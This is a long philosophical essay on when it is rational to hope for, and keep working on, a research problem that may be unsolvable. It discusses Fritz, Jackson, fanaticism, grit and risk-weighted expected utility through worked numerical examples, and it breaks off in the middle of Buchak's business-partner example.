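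One solution is infallibilism, the view that if someone knows something, there is no chance for her that it is false. On this view, either she doesn't yet know that the problem is unsolvable or she has no chance of a solution to hope for. Few philosophers accept infallibilism, because it casts doubt on many ordinary claims to knowledge. Benton also considers counting only the chances that are psychologically salient to a person, but he warns that this may no longer explain why hope and knowledge conflict, and he leaves the details to others.

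### Fritz's alternative

Fritz rejects the idea that any chance at all is enough to make a hope reasonable. He imagines a baseball fan whose team has been mathematically eliminated from the playoffs. The fan confirms this with every reliable source he can find, yet still hopes that the team will get in. Something is wrong with this hope, even though it is barely possible that all the sources are mistaken. Fritz also notes that there is a tiny chance that Bigfoot has discovered a cure for cancer. If any chance were enough, the evidence would allow us to hope that he has.

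Fritz proposes that a person's evidence allows a fitting hope if and only if it makes suspending judgement rational, where suspending judgement means having an intermediate degree of confidence, short of both belief and disbelief. "Fitting" means only that the hope suits its object as the person's evidence presents it. If someone were paid $1,000 to keep hoping, the money would be a good reason to try, but it wouldn't make the hope fitting.

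Fritz's account explains why knowledge should end a hope even when a small chance of error remains. If the evidence for a proof is strong enough for a researcher to know that her problem has no solution, she can't rationally keep an open mind about it, so her hope for a solution is no longer fitting.

Evidence that lets a researcher rationally suspend judgement about whether her problem is solvable makes it fitting for her to hope that it is and to worry that it isn't. She doesn't have to feel either. Fritz points out that people have limited attention and will always fail to have some attitudes that would be fitting.

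A person who has to give up one hope can often adopt a related one. Fritz says that someone who is certain to lose her house can no longer fittingly worry about losing it, but can worry about how hard it will be to find a new one. Similarly, a researcher who accepts a proof that her problem is unsolvable may hope that a weaker version has a solution, or that one of the proof's assumptions can be dropped. She needs to assess each of these new hopes against her evidence.

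### Is there a minimum probability?

Luc Bovens, whom Benton quotes, says that a hoper's credence must lie between one threshold close to 0 and another close to 1. He doesn't give figures, and they would be hard to choose. Hoping to win a lottery seems fine even if the ticket has one chance in ten million. The chance that every source is wrong about the baseball team might be higher, perhaps one in a million, but hoping for that seems unreasonable. Any fixed minimum low enough to allow the ticket-holder's hope would also allow the fan's.

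Fritz can treat the two cases differently because he doesn't assume that suspending judgement becomes irrational at a fixed probability. He mentions several theories on which a ticket-holder should suspend judgement about whether she will lose, however large the lottery. According to one of them, purely statistical evidence is never enough for outright belief. The fan's evidence isn't purely statistical, because it includes reports that his team is out.

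Fritz's test could permit one researcher to hope but not another, even when both have the same chance of success. Suppose Anna and Ben each give a problem a 1% chance of being solvable. Anna knows only that about one in a hundred problems of this kind has turned out to have a solution. Ben has studied an apparent proof that there is no solution, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake. If statistics alone can't justify belief, Anna may suspend judgement and hope, while Ben may have to believe the proof and stop hoping. But because their chances are the same, looking for a solution is equally worthwhile for both if the costs and benefits are also the same. Fritz allows that an unfitting hope can still be useful or admirable. His test is therefore not enough to decide whether to do the work.

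In *Rational Hope*, McCormick (2017) assesses a hope by how likely the outcome is, how good or significant it would be, how much the person benefits from hoping, and how likely the hope is to affect the outcome. She says that the more practically important a hope is, the less evidence it requires. So a 1% chance might support a hope of curing a serious disease but not a hope of solving a trivial puzzle.

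This is plausible for a hope that takes up years of someone's life. It seems too strict for hopes that take little time or effort, since it is hard to see what is wrong with briefly hoping that a puzzle has a neat answer. McCormick may accept this consequence, because Fritz cites her as someone who might deny that it is fitting to hope to win the lottery. Her rule also needs a lower limit. Otherwise a stranger could make it reasonable to hope for almost anything by promising a large enough benefit. Fritz's test would provide one, although he thinks that high stakes can themselves affect when it is rational to suspend judgement. In his example, Liz accepts a foolish bet in which she wins £1 if she was born in England and loses her home if she wasn't. She knows where she was born, but Fritz thinks she could now rationally take seriously the possibility that her parents lied to her.

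Fremstedal notes that philosophers disagree about whether hope requires more or less evidence when the stakes are higher. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing two kinds of stakes, both of which may be present in a research problem. A large benefit if the hope comes true is a reason to tolerate poor odds, as David Hume thought, while a large loss if it fails is a reason to want better odds before acting on it.

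### Does hope become less permissible by degrees?

In a passage that Fremstedal quotes, Bohn says that hope gradually becomes less permissible as contrary belief strengthens. But he says that hoping there is a God is completely impermissible only if the person transparently knows or is certain that there is none. Applied to research, this would mean that each failure that strengthens a researcher's belief that her problem is unsolvable also makes her hope a little less permissible.

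If the strength of a belief is just a person's credence, lotteries are again a counterexample. Someone with one ticket in ten million is far more confident of losing than someone with one ticket in ten, but both may hope to win, and the first person's hope doesn't seem any less permissible. Bohn could reply that neither of them outright believes that she will lose. This reply would make the principle more defensible, but the principle would then apply only to people who outright disbelieve what they hope for, and the researcher with a credence of 0.2 may not.

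The probability may instead limit how *strongly* a person should hope. Milona and Stockdale defend such a view, which Rioux describes using Martin's case of Bess, the cancer patient. They say that Bess is right to hope, because a cure is possible and would be very good, but that her hope is "overblown", because odds as low as hers aren't encouraging.

Rioux doubts that this is a separate kind of mistake. If Bess wants a cure no more than it deserves, estimates her chances correctly, and is better off for hoping, it is unclear what remains to criticise. Martin thinks strong hopes for unlikely outcomes often seem wrong because giving them up would help people achieve more of their aims. This seems right for research too. A lower estimate of the chance of success may be a reason to spend less time on a problem without making the hope of solving it unreasonable.

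### False hope and misplaced attention

People use "false hope" for several different failings. Moellendorf applies it to hope that cannot be realised. In this sense, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, every mathematician who ever hoped it was true had a false hope, even those who understood the evidence perfectly. *Wanting to pull clouds* describes the common idea of false hope as hope that rests on lies or misconceptions, and this seems more useful as a criticism.

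Chignell's account is similar. He says someone has a false hope if she is misinformed about, or improperly distracted from, how unlikely the outcome is. A cancer patient who knows that very few people recover, and hopes to be one of them, doesn't have a false hope in this sense. It would be a mistake for her to refuse to write a will because she expected to recover, or for a lottery player to buy a yacht on credit. But Chignell thinks the mistake lies in the expectation and behaviour that follow the hope, and that the hope itself may be reasonable.

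McCormick criticizes a movement that tells sick people to ignore the evidence and believe that they will recover. She allows that people may sometimes believe for reasons other than evidence, but she thinks this advice encourages self-deception. She says a person can often rationally hope against the evidence when believing against it would be irrational or impossible. Someone who hopes can admit how bad the odds are, whereas an optimist may have to deceive himself about them. McCormick also warns that false hope can be an excuse for inaction, when people hope for a change instead of working for it. A researcher could do this by hoping that somebody else will solve the hardest part of her problem.

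Hope might also lead to errors through its effect on attention. In *The Focus Theory of Hope*, Chignell (2022) argues that a person who hopes for an outcome wants it, presupposes that it is possible, and is disposed to focus on it in a certain way. He suggests that this disposition explains why hope has moral and practical norms beyond those for desires and for assumptions about what is possible. If he is right, two people could have the same desires and the same accurate estimate of the odds, and one of them could still be hoping badly because of what she attends to.

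Attention can distort a researcher's estimate of the chance that a problem is solvable, even if she reasons correctly from everything she notices. Suppose that each of her experiments has a 0.6 chance of a favourable result if the problem is solvable and a 0.4 chance if it isn't, and that the results are otherwise independent. She starts with a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. After five favourable and five unfavourable results, the evidence balances, so her credence should still be 0.2. But if she overlooks two of the unfavourable results, she will multiply her odds by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 2.25, and her credence will rise to 0.36.

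A researcher who ignores unfavourable results breaks a second principle of Clifford's, which Fremstedal quotes in Peter van Inwagen's wording: it is wrong to ignore evidence relevant to one's beliefs, or to dismiss it in a "facile" way. She can break this principle without believing that her problem is solvable, because she still needs those results to estimate fairly how likely a solution is. Paying some attention to her worries may help, since someone worried that a problem has no solution is less likely to forget the experiments that suggest it has none.

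### Which rules of evidence apply to hope?

The rules for estimating probabilities also apply to hope. A researcher should base her estimate of her chance of success on all her relevant evidence and keep it consistent with her other estimates. Rioux thinks these rules don't constrain hope very tightly, because someone can hope strongly for an outcome she thinks is unlikely.

Unlike belief, hope doesn't require sufficient evidence, and there is no general requirement that the outcome be more likely than not. It is less clear whether a researcher who justifiably believes that a problem has no solution may still hope for one. Benton's principle permits this hope if there is some chance that she is wrong and she doesn't know that she is right. Fritz's permits it only if suspending judgement would also be rational for her. Many researchers who think a solution unlikely could meet Fritz's requirement,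 because their evidence doesn't require them to believe that their problem is unsolvable.

A bad estimate doesn't always make a hope unreasonable. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of success at 20% when her evidence supports only 5%. She should correct the estimate, but she can reasonably keep hoping if she would still think 5% was enough. If she hopes only because she thinks the chance is 20%, she should be willing to give up the hope along with the estimate.

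## How can hope make effort rational when success is unlikely?

A researcher who thinks her problem has a 20% chance of being solvable may reasonably hope for a solution. But that hope justifies a year of work only if a solution would be valuable enough to make up for the poor odds, and if she couldn't do more good by spending the year on something else.

### Acting as if something were true

Jackson (2020), in *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, argues that hope can make it rational to *accept* a proposition, which means acting as if it were true. A person who accepts that her problem is solvable uses this as a premise in deciding what to do. Jackson counts acceptance as an action rather than a state of mind, so whatever makes actions rational should also make acceptance rational.

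Jackson considers two standard theories of rational action. According to decision theory, people should choose the action with the highest expected value, calculated from their credences and the value of each outcome. According to the belief-desire model, they should act in ways that suit their beliefs and desires. Both theories combine a view of how things are with a view of how good or bad outcomes would be, and she argues that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

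Confidence alone is sometimes enough to make an action rational. Someone who has missed a flight should try to book another one, however much she wishes that she had caught it. At the other extreme, Jackson imagines a person whose brother has been missing for so long that he is very probably dead. The person still puts up posters and spends a lot of time searching, because finding him alive would be so good. In another case, a lost hiker who has run out of food and water comes to a crevice that he probably can't jump across. He should try, because the jump is his only chance of survival. Jackson adapts this case from William James's climber, but she leaves aside the help that confidence might give the hiker and asks whether the attempt is rational when the odds are poor.

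The stakes can also make it irrational to act on a hope. Jackson describes someone who hopes the ice on a lake is solid because crossing it would greatly shorten her walk. The ice probably isn't solid, so she shouldn't cross. If crossing were the only way to reach her trapped child, it might be rational to try, even though the ice would be no stronger. In general, Jackson argues, acting on a hope is more likely to be rational when the hope is more likely to come true, and when there is more to gain if it does and less to lose if it doesn't.

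Hope requires less confidence than belief or faith, but in her scheme it requires the strongest desire. She says faith makes acceptance rational in all or almost all cases, belief in most, and hope in many. The claim about hope is about hopes that people build their lives around, since a mild hope, such as that a cashier has a nice day, rarely gives anyone a reason to do much. In one of her examples, a religious person's credence in God has fallen to 0.2, the same as the researcher's credence in a solution. He thinks God probably doesn't exist, but he keeps praying and going to church because knowing God would be so valuable.

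Jackson isn't trying to say which desires are reasonable, and this limits what her argument can show about research. A researcher might badly want to solve a problem because a colleague told her she couldn't. The strength of that desire may help make the work rational for her, but it gives a funding body no reason to pay for it. To show that the work is worthwhile for other people, the researcher has to say what a solution would be worth to them.

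The hiker and the searcher also have few good alternatives. If the hiker stays where he is, he will die. Most researchers could work on something else, so they have to compare working on the problem they hope to solve with other uses of their time.

### What is a year of work worth?

Suppose that a solution to the researcher's problem would be worth 1,000 units of value and that a year of work costs 10. Let *c* be her credence that the problem is solvable, in the sense that people could find a solution in the time available. If it is solvable, a year of her work has a 10% chance of solving it. Her expected gain before costs is therefore

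*c* × 0.1 × 1,000 = 100*c*.

The expected gain from the work, 100*c*, exceeds the 10 she gives up whenever *c* is more than 0.1. At her actual credence of 0.2, she expects to gain 20. The work therefore has a positive expected return, even though she thinks the problem is probably unsolvable and that she has only a 2% chance of solving it this year. If a solution were worth only 500, she would break even at a credence of 0.2.

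But suppose she could spend the year on another project that is worth 25 after costs. The unsolved problem is now the better choice only if 100*c* − 10 is more than 25, so *c* has to be above 0.35. Her problem has an expected return of only 10 after costs, so she should take the other project. A colleague with a credence of 0.4 would expect a return of 30 and should choose the unsolved problem, even though she too thinks it is probably unsolvable.

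The 10% figure should be the chance that the researcher's own work makes the difference. If fifty other people are trying the same method and one of them would find the solution a month after she did, her work would bring the solution forward by only a month, which is worth much less than 1,000.

She also has to use "solvable" in the same sense throughout. In the example at the start, her credence was 0.5 that a solution exists and 0.2 that people could find it in time. If she starts with 0.5, a year's work has only a 4% chance of success given that a solution exists, so her overall chance is still 2%. If she multiplied 0.5 by the 10%, she would expect a return of 40 after costs and wrongly conclude that her problem was better than the other project.

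### Acting on a chance and finding out

If the researcher accepted that her problem was solvable *before* choosing a project, she would make the wrong choice. Using that as a premise sets *c* at 1, which gives the problem an expected return of 90, far more than the project worth 25. She would get the same answer whether her real credence was 0.2 or 0.001. So she needs to use her real credence when deciding whether to work on the problem.

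Acceptance is more useful after a researcher has chosen her problem. When she decides which method to try, she can assume that some method will work, because if none will, it doesn't matter much which one she tries. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, whom Jackson quotes, speaks of taking a proposition as a premise "in a particular context", so a researcher can accept in the laboratory that her problem is solvable without accepting it when she plans her finances. Jackson also says that what acceptance involves depends on a person's other beliefs and desires. For example, a teacher at a secular school may accept that God exists without trying to convert her students.

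It may even be misleading to say that people in Jackson's cases act as if their hopes were true. Like the castaway who lights a bonfire, the woman who puts up posters of her brother acts only on a chance of success, and she needn't also keep paying his rent.

Unlike the hiker, the researcher may be able to find out more before she commits herself. Suppose that a short preliminary study costs 2 and would tell her for certain whether her problem is solvable, leaving her time to do either project afterwards. There is a 0.2 chance that the answer is yes, in which case she works on the problem and expects a return of 90. Otherwise she takes the other project and gets 25. The expected return of doing the study first is

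0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 25 − 2 = 36,

which is better than the 25 she would get by going straight to the other project.

A real study would be less reliable. Suppose it gives a positive result for every solvable problem but also for a quarter of the unsolvable ones. The chance of a positive result for her problem is then 40%, and if she gets one, her credence rises to 0.5 and she expects a return of 40 from the full project. The whole plan's expected return is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 − 2 = 29, which is still better than 25.

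While she carries out the study, the researcher isn't acting as if her problem were solvable, because a colleague who hoped to show that it was unsolvable could run the same study. She only needs to be uncertain enough that the result could change her plans. Some problems don't allow a quick study like this, and the only way to learn whether they have solutions is to spend years trying to solve them.

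### Does hope add anything?

These calculations use the researcher's credence, the value of a solution and the costs, but not hope. A colleague who agrees with every figure but feels no hope has the same reason to do the work. Hope therefore seems to add nothing to the justification that credence and value provide.

One reply is that the researcher's credence and desire are themselves parts of her hope. This is true on the standard account, and Jackson doesn't argue for much more. But value can justify work even when the worker doesn't desire the result. An engineer might work on the problem for her salary and not care whether anyone solves it. If she had the same chance of success and used the same resources, her work would be just as worthwhile as the hopeful researcher's.

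*Hope as a Source of Grit* (Rioux, 2022) gives hope a larger role. It begins with two pairs of people who seem to differ only in hope. Gabriel and Jules have each spent two years writing a first novel, and the same six publishers have rejected both books. Jules gives up and looks for other work, while Gabriel keeps revising his manuscript and sending it out. Emily and Tony's son disappeared eight years ago. Tony is still searching for him, but Emily has stopped. Rioux says that the members of each pair want success equally strongly and agree that it is unlikely, but that it seems rational for the hopeful one to continue and for the other to stop.

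If two people had the same credences and gave the same value to every outcome, they could rationally choose differently under expected value theory only if the options were exactly tied. But the people in the stories may differ in other ways. Emily has started a new life with one of the detectives, so she would presumably give up more by going back to the search than Tony does by continuing it. This could explain why she may stop and he may go on, even if hope isn't a reason for anything. The novelists are harder to explain this way, because their story doesn't mention any such difference between them.

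Adrienne Martin suggests that hope motivates people by leading them to fantasise. In her example, a young writer who is trying to get pregnant imagines working on her novel while her baby naps, and thinks that motherhood might give her new emotions to write about. Rioux objects that hope would then contribute only by strengthening a desire, and that fantasies can also reveal drawbacks. The objection seems right, although fantasies may still improve a researcher's estimates. If she imagines having a solution and notices that it would also settle a neighbouring problem, she has a reason to value the solution at more than 1,000.

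Cheshire Calhoun thinks hope helps people after they have decided to pursue a project. In her view, low odds can make them feel their effort is wasted, even when they have good reason to pursue the project. Hope helps them continue by giving them a sense of a future in which they succeed. She thinks hope shouldn't affect the decision itself, because it could do so only by distorting their estimate of the odds. Rioux replies that hope could instead change how much weight they give to the best outcome, though this requires a more permissive theory of choice than expected value.

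Calhoun's proposal fits the researcher's situation well. Suppose that without hope she would drop ideas too soon, so that a year's work on a solvable problem would have only a 5% chance of success. At a credence of 0.2, her expected gain would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10, which only covers her costs. With hope, her chance is 10% and her expected gain is 20. Hope would then make the work worth doing, but only by raising her chance of success. None of these philosophers measures the size of this effect. Hope could also lower her chance of success if it made her less careful in checking a promising result.

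Hope might also affect which projects people consider. If Chignell is right that hoping disposes people to focus on the desired outcome, a hopeful researcher may work out what a solution would be worth, while a colleague who thinks only about the poor odds does not. The colleague could then miss a good project even if her credence were accurate. Even so, the project would be good because of its odds, value and costs, and hope would only have helped someone to notice it. The objection therefore seems right about what makes the work worthwhile, but hope can help to explain why a particular person does it, and perhaps how well.

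### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The more valuable a solution is, the lower the researcher's credence can be. If a solution is worth *V*, her work has positive expected value whenever her credence *c* is above 100 ÷ *V*. When *V* is 1,000, she needs a credence above 0.1, but when *V* is a billion, anything above one in ten million is enough. So it seems she could defend almost any hope by saying that a solution would be enormously valuable.

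Philosophers call the view behind this reasoning *fanaticism*. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the view that any chance of success above zero is better than any guaranteed finite amount of value if success would be valuable enough, even when failure yields nothing. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept this if there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

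Harris, in *summary in defence of fanaticism*, gives an example close to research on a problem that may have no solution. A donor can give £1,500 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, where it will very probably save a life, or to a project to create computer simulations of brains, which could allow valuable lives to continue indefinitely. The project's own staff would admit that it will probably fail, because what they are attempting is probably physically impossible. If success would be valuable enough, the project has the higher expected value, but many people would still give the money to the mosquito-net charity.

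One response is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat them as zero however large the benefit, because otherwise they could end up poor or close to death for gains they will almost certainly never receive. Nicholas Smith defends a weaker view, that people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to.

A rule of this kind is hard to apply to research, because work divides into small parts. The researcher has a 2% chance of solving her problem this year. If she works 2,000 hours and each minute contributes equally, any one minute has about one chance in six million of making the difference. Under a rule of ignoring chances below one in a million, she would never have a reason to work another minute, although the year as a whole is worthwhile. Similarly, ten thousand researchers who each added one chance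 in two million would together have about a 0.5% chance of success, but if each rounded her own contribution down to zero, nobody would do the work. Defenders of the rule could apply it to whole projects or groups, but they would then have to say what counts as one project.

The rule of ignoring small probabilities can also make people reckless. A researcher who followed it would choose an experiment with a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone in a city if it were a few pounds cheaper than the alternative.

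A different reason for rounding down is that people can't estimate tiny probabilities accurately. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is rarely precise enough to fix the probability of a very improbable outcome, and that this sometimes justifies treating it as zero. Suppose a solution is worth a billion and a year of work costs 10. If the researcher's overall chance of success is one in ten million, she expects a gain of 100, but if it is one in a billion, she expects a gain of only 1. She probably can't tell from her evidence which figure is closer, so she can't tell whether the work is worthwhile. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't show that she should use zero. If she thought the two figures equally likely, her average estimate would be about one in twenty million, and her expected gain of about 50 would still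 exceed the cost.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, but not all improbable ones. The draft compares two offers. In one, a shifty stranger asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord asks for your pocket change and promises to release medicine that would save millions of children, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, it seems reasonable to walk away from the stranger but not from the warlord. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits what we know about the weather, whereas the stranger's magic would overturn our best understanding of the world.

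Kaczmarek counts an outcome as outlandish only if it requires theories in which a person has hardly any confidence. This matters in research because people are often unsure which theory is right. If a physicist is equally confident in two rival theories, she shouldn't ignore an outcome just because one of them rules it out. A solution also isn't outlandish for the researcher, who gives it a credence of 0.2, even if any single attempt is very unlikely to succeed. The proposal would let her ignore a method that worked only if most of what she believed about her field was wrong. But it still needs a cut-off for how little confidence in a theory counts as hardly any, so it doesn't completely avoid the difficulties of ignoring small probabilities.

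Any way of avoiding fanaticism seems to have some unattractive consequence. Beckstead and Thomas show this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, and a series of trades can illustrate their argument. Suppose the researcher begins with a project that is certain to succeed. Someone offers her another project whose chance of success is 1% lower in relative terms, but whose benefit is a thousand times greater. This looks like a good trade, so she accepts it, and she keeps accepting trades on the same terms. After about 1,375 trades, she has a one-in-a-million chance of an almost unimaginable benefit. If every trade was an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves her with something better than she started with, then she should prefer this remote chance to the project that was certain to succeed. Otherwise, either she should have refused some trade, giving up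 a vast improvement to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or a series of improvements can leave her with something no better than she started with.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that people should accept the remote chance because the alternatives are worse. One problem with rejecting fanaticism is that people's choices can then depend on events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This can happen, for example, if extra value counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it. The researcher would then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether her project was worth the risk. Wilkinson defends an argument of this kind against more recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

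But many people will find fanaticism harder to accept than an odd dependence on ancient Egypt. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares theories of choice with classical mechanics, which works well for medium-sized objects at ordinary speeds but fails for very small masses and very high speeds. If the comparison is apt, the researcher can trust expected value when her chance of success is 2% without also trusting it at one in a trillion. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) defends an intermediate view, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most thoroughgoing forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, two researchers with the same evidence and values might reasonably disagree about whether a very remote chance is worth years of work.

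Even someone who accepts fanaticism has to compare projects, and enormous stakes can make this harder. In Pascal's wager, the reward for committing oneself to God is infinite, so any credence above zero seems enough. Jackson (2023), in *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, says that a person with a credence of 0.01 may be too doubtful to have faith but can still take the wager in hope, by acting as if God exists. But several religions promise an infinite reward, so she can't choose between them by the size of the reward. Jackson thinks the most plausible answer is that, other things being equal, she should choose the most probable religion.

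A researcher who defends her work by citing an enormous benefit should also ask whether her other options might produce one. Suppose she has one chance in ten million of finding a solution worth a billion, for an expected gain of 100. The other project is still worth 25, but it also has one chance in a million of leading to something else worth a billion. This adds 1,000 to its expected value and makes it a much better choice. The researcher might easily overlook that chance because she has spent years thinking about her own problem and has never asked what the other project might lead to.

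## Can hope sustain years of work, and when should it end?

A researcher may have good reason to start on a problem but not to continue after ten years without a solution. Each failed year is some evidence that the problem can't be solved, so it should make her less confident that it can be, even if she goes on hoping.

### How much does a failed year count?

Suppose, as before, that a solution is worth 1,000, a year of work costs 10, and a year's work has a 10% chance of finding a solution if the problem is solvable. The work then pays for itself only while the researcher's credence is above 0.1. Clara, a more optimistic colleague, starts with a credence of 0.5. If the problem is unsolvable, she is certain to fail every year. If it is solvable, her chance of failing *n* years in a row is 0.9ⁿ. After *n* failed years, her credence should therefore be

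0.5 × 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5) = 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.9ⁿ + 1).

| Failed years | Clara's credence | Expected return on the next year, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 15.9 |
| 21 | 0.099 | −0.1 |
| 30 | 0.041 | −5.9 |

After twenty-one failed years, another year of Clara's work is no longer worth its cost. The researcher who started with a 0.2 probability that the problem is solvable reaches the same point after eight. When Clara should stop also depends heavily on what else she could do. If she could spend each year on another project worth 25 after costs, she should switch after only six years, when she still thinks there is about a one in three chance that the problem is solvable.

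If Clara plans at the outset to work for up to twenty-one years, she has about a 45% chance of solving the problem. There is a 50% chance that it is unsolvable and about a 5% chance that she will give up on a solvable problem. So if someone else solves it later, that won't show that she was wrong to stop.

Clara might explain her failures by saying that the problem is harder than she thought. Suppose that after ten years she decides a year's work never had more than a 1% chance of success, even if the problem is solvable. Ten failures are then only weak evidence that it is unsolvable, and her credence that it is solvable should still be about 0.47. But the same explanation lowers the expected value of the next year's work to 0.47 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about 5, which is half of what it costs.

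Partial results can change whether a researcher should continue. Suppose that in her twenty-first year Clara proves something she would be three times as likely to find if the problem were solvable as if it were not. Her credence that it is solvable should then be about 0.25 rather than 0.099, and she would have good reason to continue.

### Should commitment make bad news count for less?

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that someone committed to a difficult goal may reasonably lose confidence more slowly than an onlooker would. They focus on people who give up on a goal they still value. A doctoral student who leaves academia after several journals reject her papers may do so because she takes the rejections as evidence that she will never succeed, rather than because she is weak-willed. But long projects nearly always go through bad periods, and a person who switched whenever another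 option looked better would seldom finish one.

Morton and Paul's solution concerns how strong new evidence must be before a person revises her view of her chances, which they call her evidential threshold. They think rational people can often draw different conclusions from the same evidence about a distant goal, so more than one threshold can be reasonable. Practical considerations may then favour a threshold high enough to protect her from giving up too early. For example, a student still choosing a subject might rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her quit.

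Morton and Paul deny that the usefulness of confidence is evidence that the student will succeed. The bad exam should affect how she studies, and she should keep track of such results, because if they continue she will have to lower her expectations sharply. Her commitment also doesn't cancel the evidence she already had. An adult who has often tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't reasonably expect a career as a world-class runner just because they have resolved to have one.

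This is plausible for the physics student, since it is unclear what one bad exam shows. Clara has much less room for disagreement. If she accepts the starting credence of 0.5 and the 10% annual chance, ten failures bring her to 0.26 whether or not she is committed to the problem. She could dispute the figures, but lowering the 10% doesn't help her, as we have seen. Morton and Paul prefer to state their view in terms of outright beliefs about the likelihood of success, and they don't work out the details for credences. Few researchers have figures as definite as Clara's, so some room for disagreement remains, but it is suspicious if a researcher uses it only after the failures.

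*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul's view makes it hard to see how a person's thinking before she commits herself should fit with her thinking afterwards. The same setback could stop Clara from choosing a problem on Monday but not make her leave it on Friday. Morton and Paul accept this kind of difference, saying that only the committed person needs protection from premature despair. That explains why she might want a higher threshold for giving up, but if she knows that she has one, she can also ask what an onlooker would conclude. It is hard to see why she should disregard the answer when deciding how to spend the next five years.

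Jackson rejects Morton and Paul's view in a footnote and refers instead to her own account of hope, on which a person doesn't need to protect her confidence. As evidence against success builds up, she can move from belief to faith and then to hope, and acting on the commitment can remain rational if success would be valuable enough. Jackson also describes the opposite change, in which a graduate student may lose her initial enthusiasm but carry on because she still believes the degree is a good idea. Jackson thinks people should give up a commitment when they have lost both the evidence and the desire behind it, and sometimes when they would lose a lot by being wrong.

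Morton and Paul had already argued against relying on hope in this way. They compare it to keeping two sets of books, since the person predicts failure by one standard and plans for success by another. They liken someone who acts as though she were likely to become a celebrated novelist, despite thinking she has very little chance, to someone climbing a ladder she believes is unsound. They think hope is easier to justify for people with no good alternatives, such as the seriously ill or the unjustly imprisoned.

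The comparison is a good objection to people who act as though success were likely, but not to Clara, who can continue after ten years because a credence of 0.26 is enough to make the work worthwhile. She uses the same credence to predict and to plan. But Morton and Paul are right that alternatives matter, since the other project would have been a good reason for her to leave four years earlier.

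### Giving more weight to the best outcome

Rioux agrees that resilient beliefs can help people persevere, but thinks hope can also do so on its own. In her example, Gabriel and Jules want equally to become novelists and agree about the odds. She says they differ in how they weigh doing something that might go very well against doing something that is very likely to go fairly well. Gabriel pays more attention to how good it would be to become a novelist than to how unlikely it is, so he gives more weight to the first aim and keeps writing. Jules gives more weight to the second and looks for a job.

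To show that both choices can be rational, Rioux uses a theory of choice developed by Lara Buchak. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, gives a general formula for the *risk-weighted expected utility* of an option. If the option has only two possible outcomes, the formula reduces to

REU = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)],

where *u* measures how valuable each outcome is to the person, *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* is her risk function. The function turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. It gives 0 a weight of 0 and 1 a weight of 1, and the weight never falls as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-inclined person gives the better outcome more weight than its probability, and a risk-avoidant person gives it less.

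Suppose someone can have 10 units of utility for certain, or an 8% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 8, so under ordinary expected utility theory she should take the 10. But if she is risk-inclined and her risk function is √*p*, she gives the 100 a weight of about 0.28. The gamble is then worth about 28 to her, and she should take it. For a risk-avoidant person whose function is *p*², it is worth only 0.64. A slight inclination toward risk is enough to favor the gamble, since a function of *p*^0.9 makes it worth about 10.3.

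Clara's attitude to risk could therefore greatly affect when she stops. If she considers each year separately and uses *p*^0.9, she should stop after twenty-seven failed years instead of twenty-one. If she uses √*p*, she should stop after sixty-six. She could agree with an ordinary expected-utility maximiser about all the evidence and still work on the problem for the rest of her life.

Rioux says it is unreasonable to give the best outcome so much weight that it undermines the person's other projects and goals. Gabriel, for example, might be unreasonable if repeatedly sending out his manuscript kept him from other things he values and is more likely to achieve. Buchak also rules out considering *only* the best possible outcome. Almost any action has some chance of leading to something wonderful, so a person who did this would have no way to choose between actions.

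But Rioux thinks a wide range of weightings is reasonable, so her account does little to help Clara decide when to stop. It also gives a funding body no reason to share Clara's taste for risk. Morton and Paul point out that most people are risk-averse in many situations and that risk-averse people can still persevere. This is compatible with Rioux's view, because she claims only that hope is one source of perseverance.

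Cheshire Calhoun worries that if hope makes people focus on their goal, they will miss evidence that they should give up. Rioux replies that a person can think less about the odds and still notice when they change, though she admits that this balance can be hard to maintain. A researcher probably shouldn't rely on noticing, so she can set aside a day to count her failures and focus on the goal the rest of the time.

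### Keeping a commitment after bad news

Buchak's own defence of perseverance is about people who *dislike* risk. On her account, someone who has faith in a claim is willing to take a risk on it without first looking for more evidence, and to carry on if some contrary evidence appears. In her main example, Mary is choosing between her colleague Andy and Bob as a business partner. She is 90% confident that Andy is innocent of fraud, but an investigation is about to report on him. A partnership with Andy is worth 9 to her if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty. A partnership with Bob is worth 7 either way.

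Mary thinks there is a 12% chance that the report will find Andy guilty, which would lower her credence in his innocence to about 0.83. Her risk function is *p*². Before the report, she values her options as follows:

- Partner with Andy whatever the report finds: −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1
- Partner with Bob: 7
- Partner with Andy, but switch to Bob if the report finds Andy guilty: about 7.05

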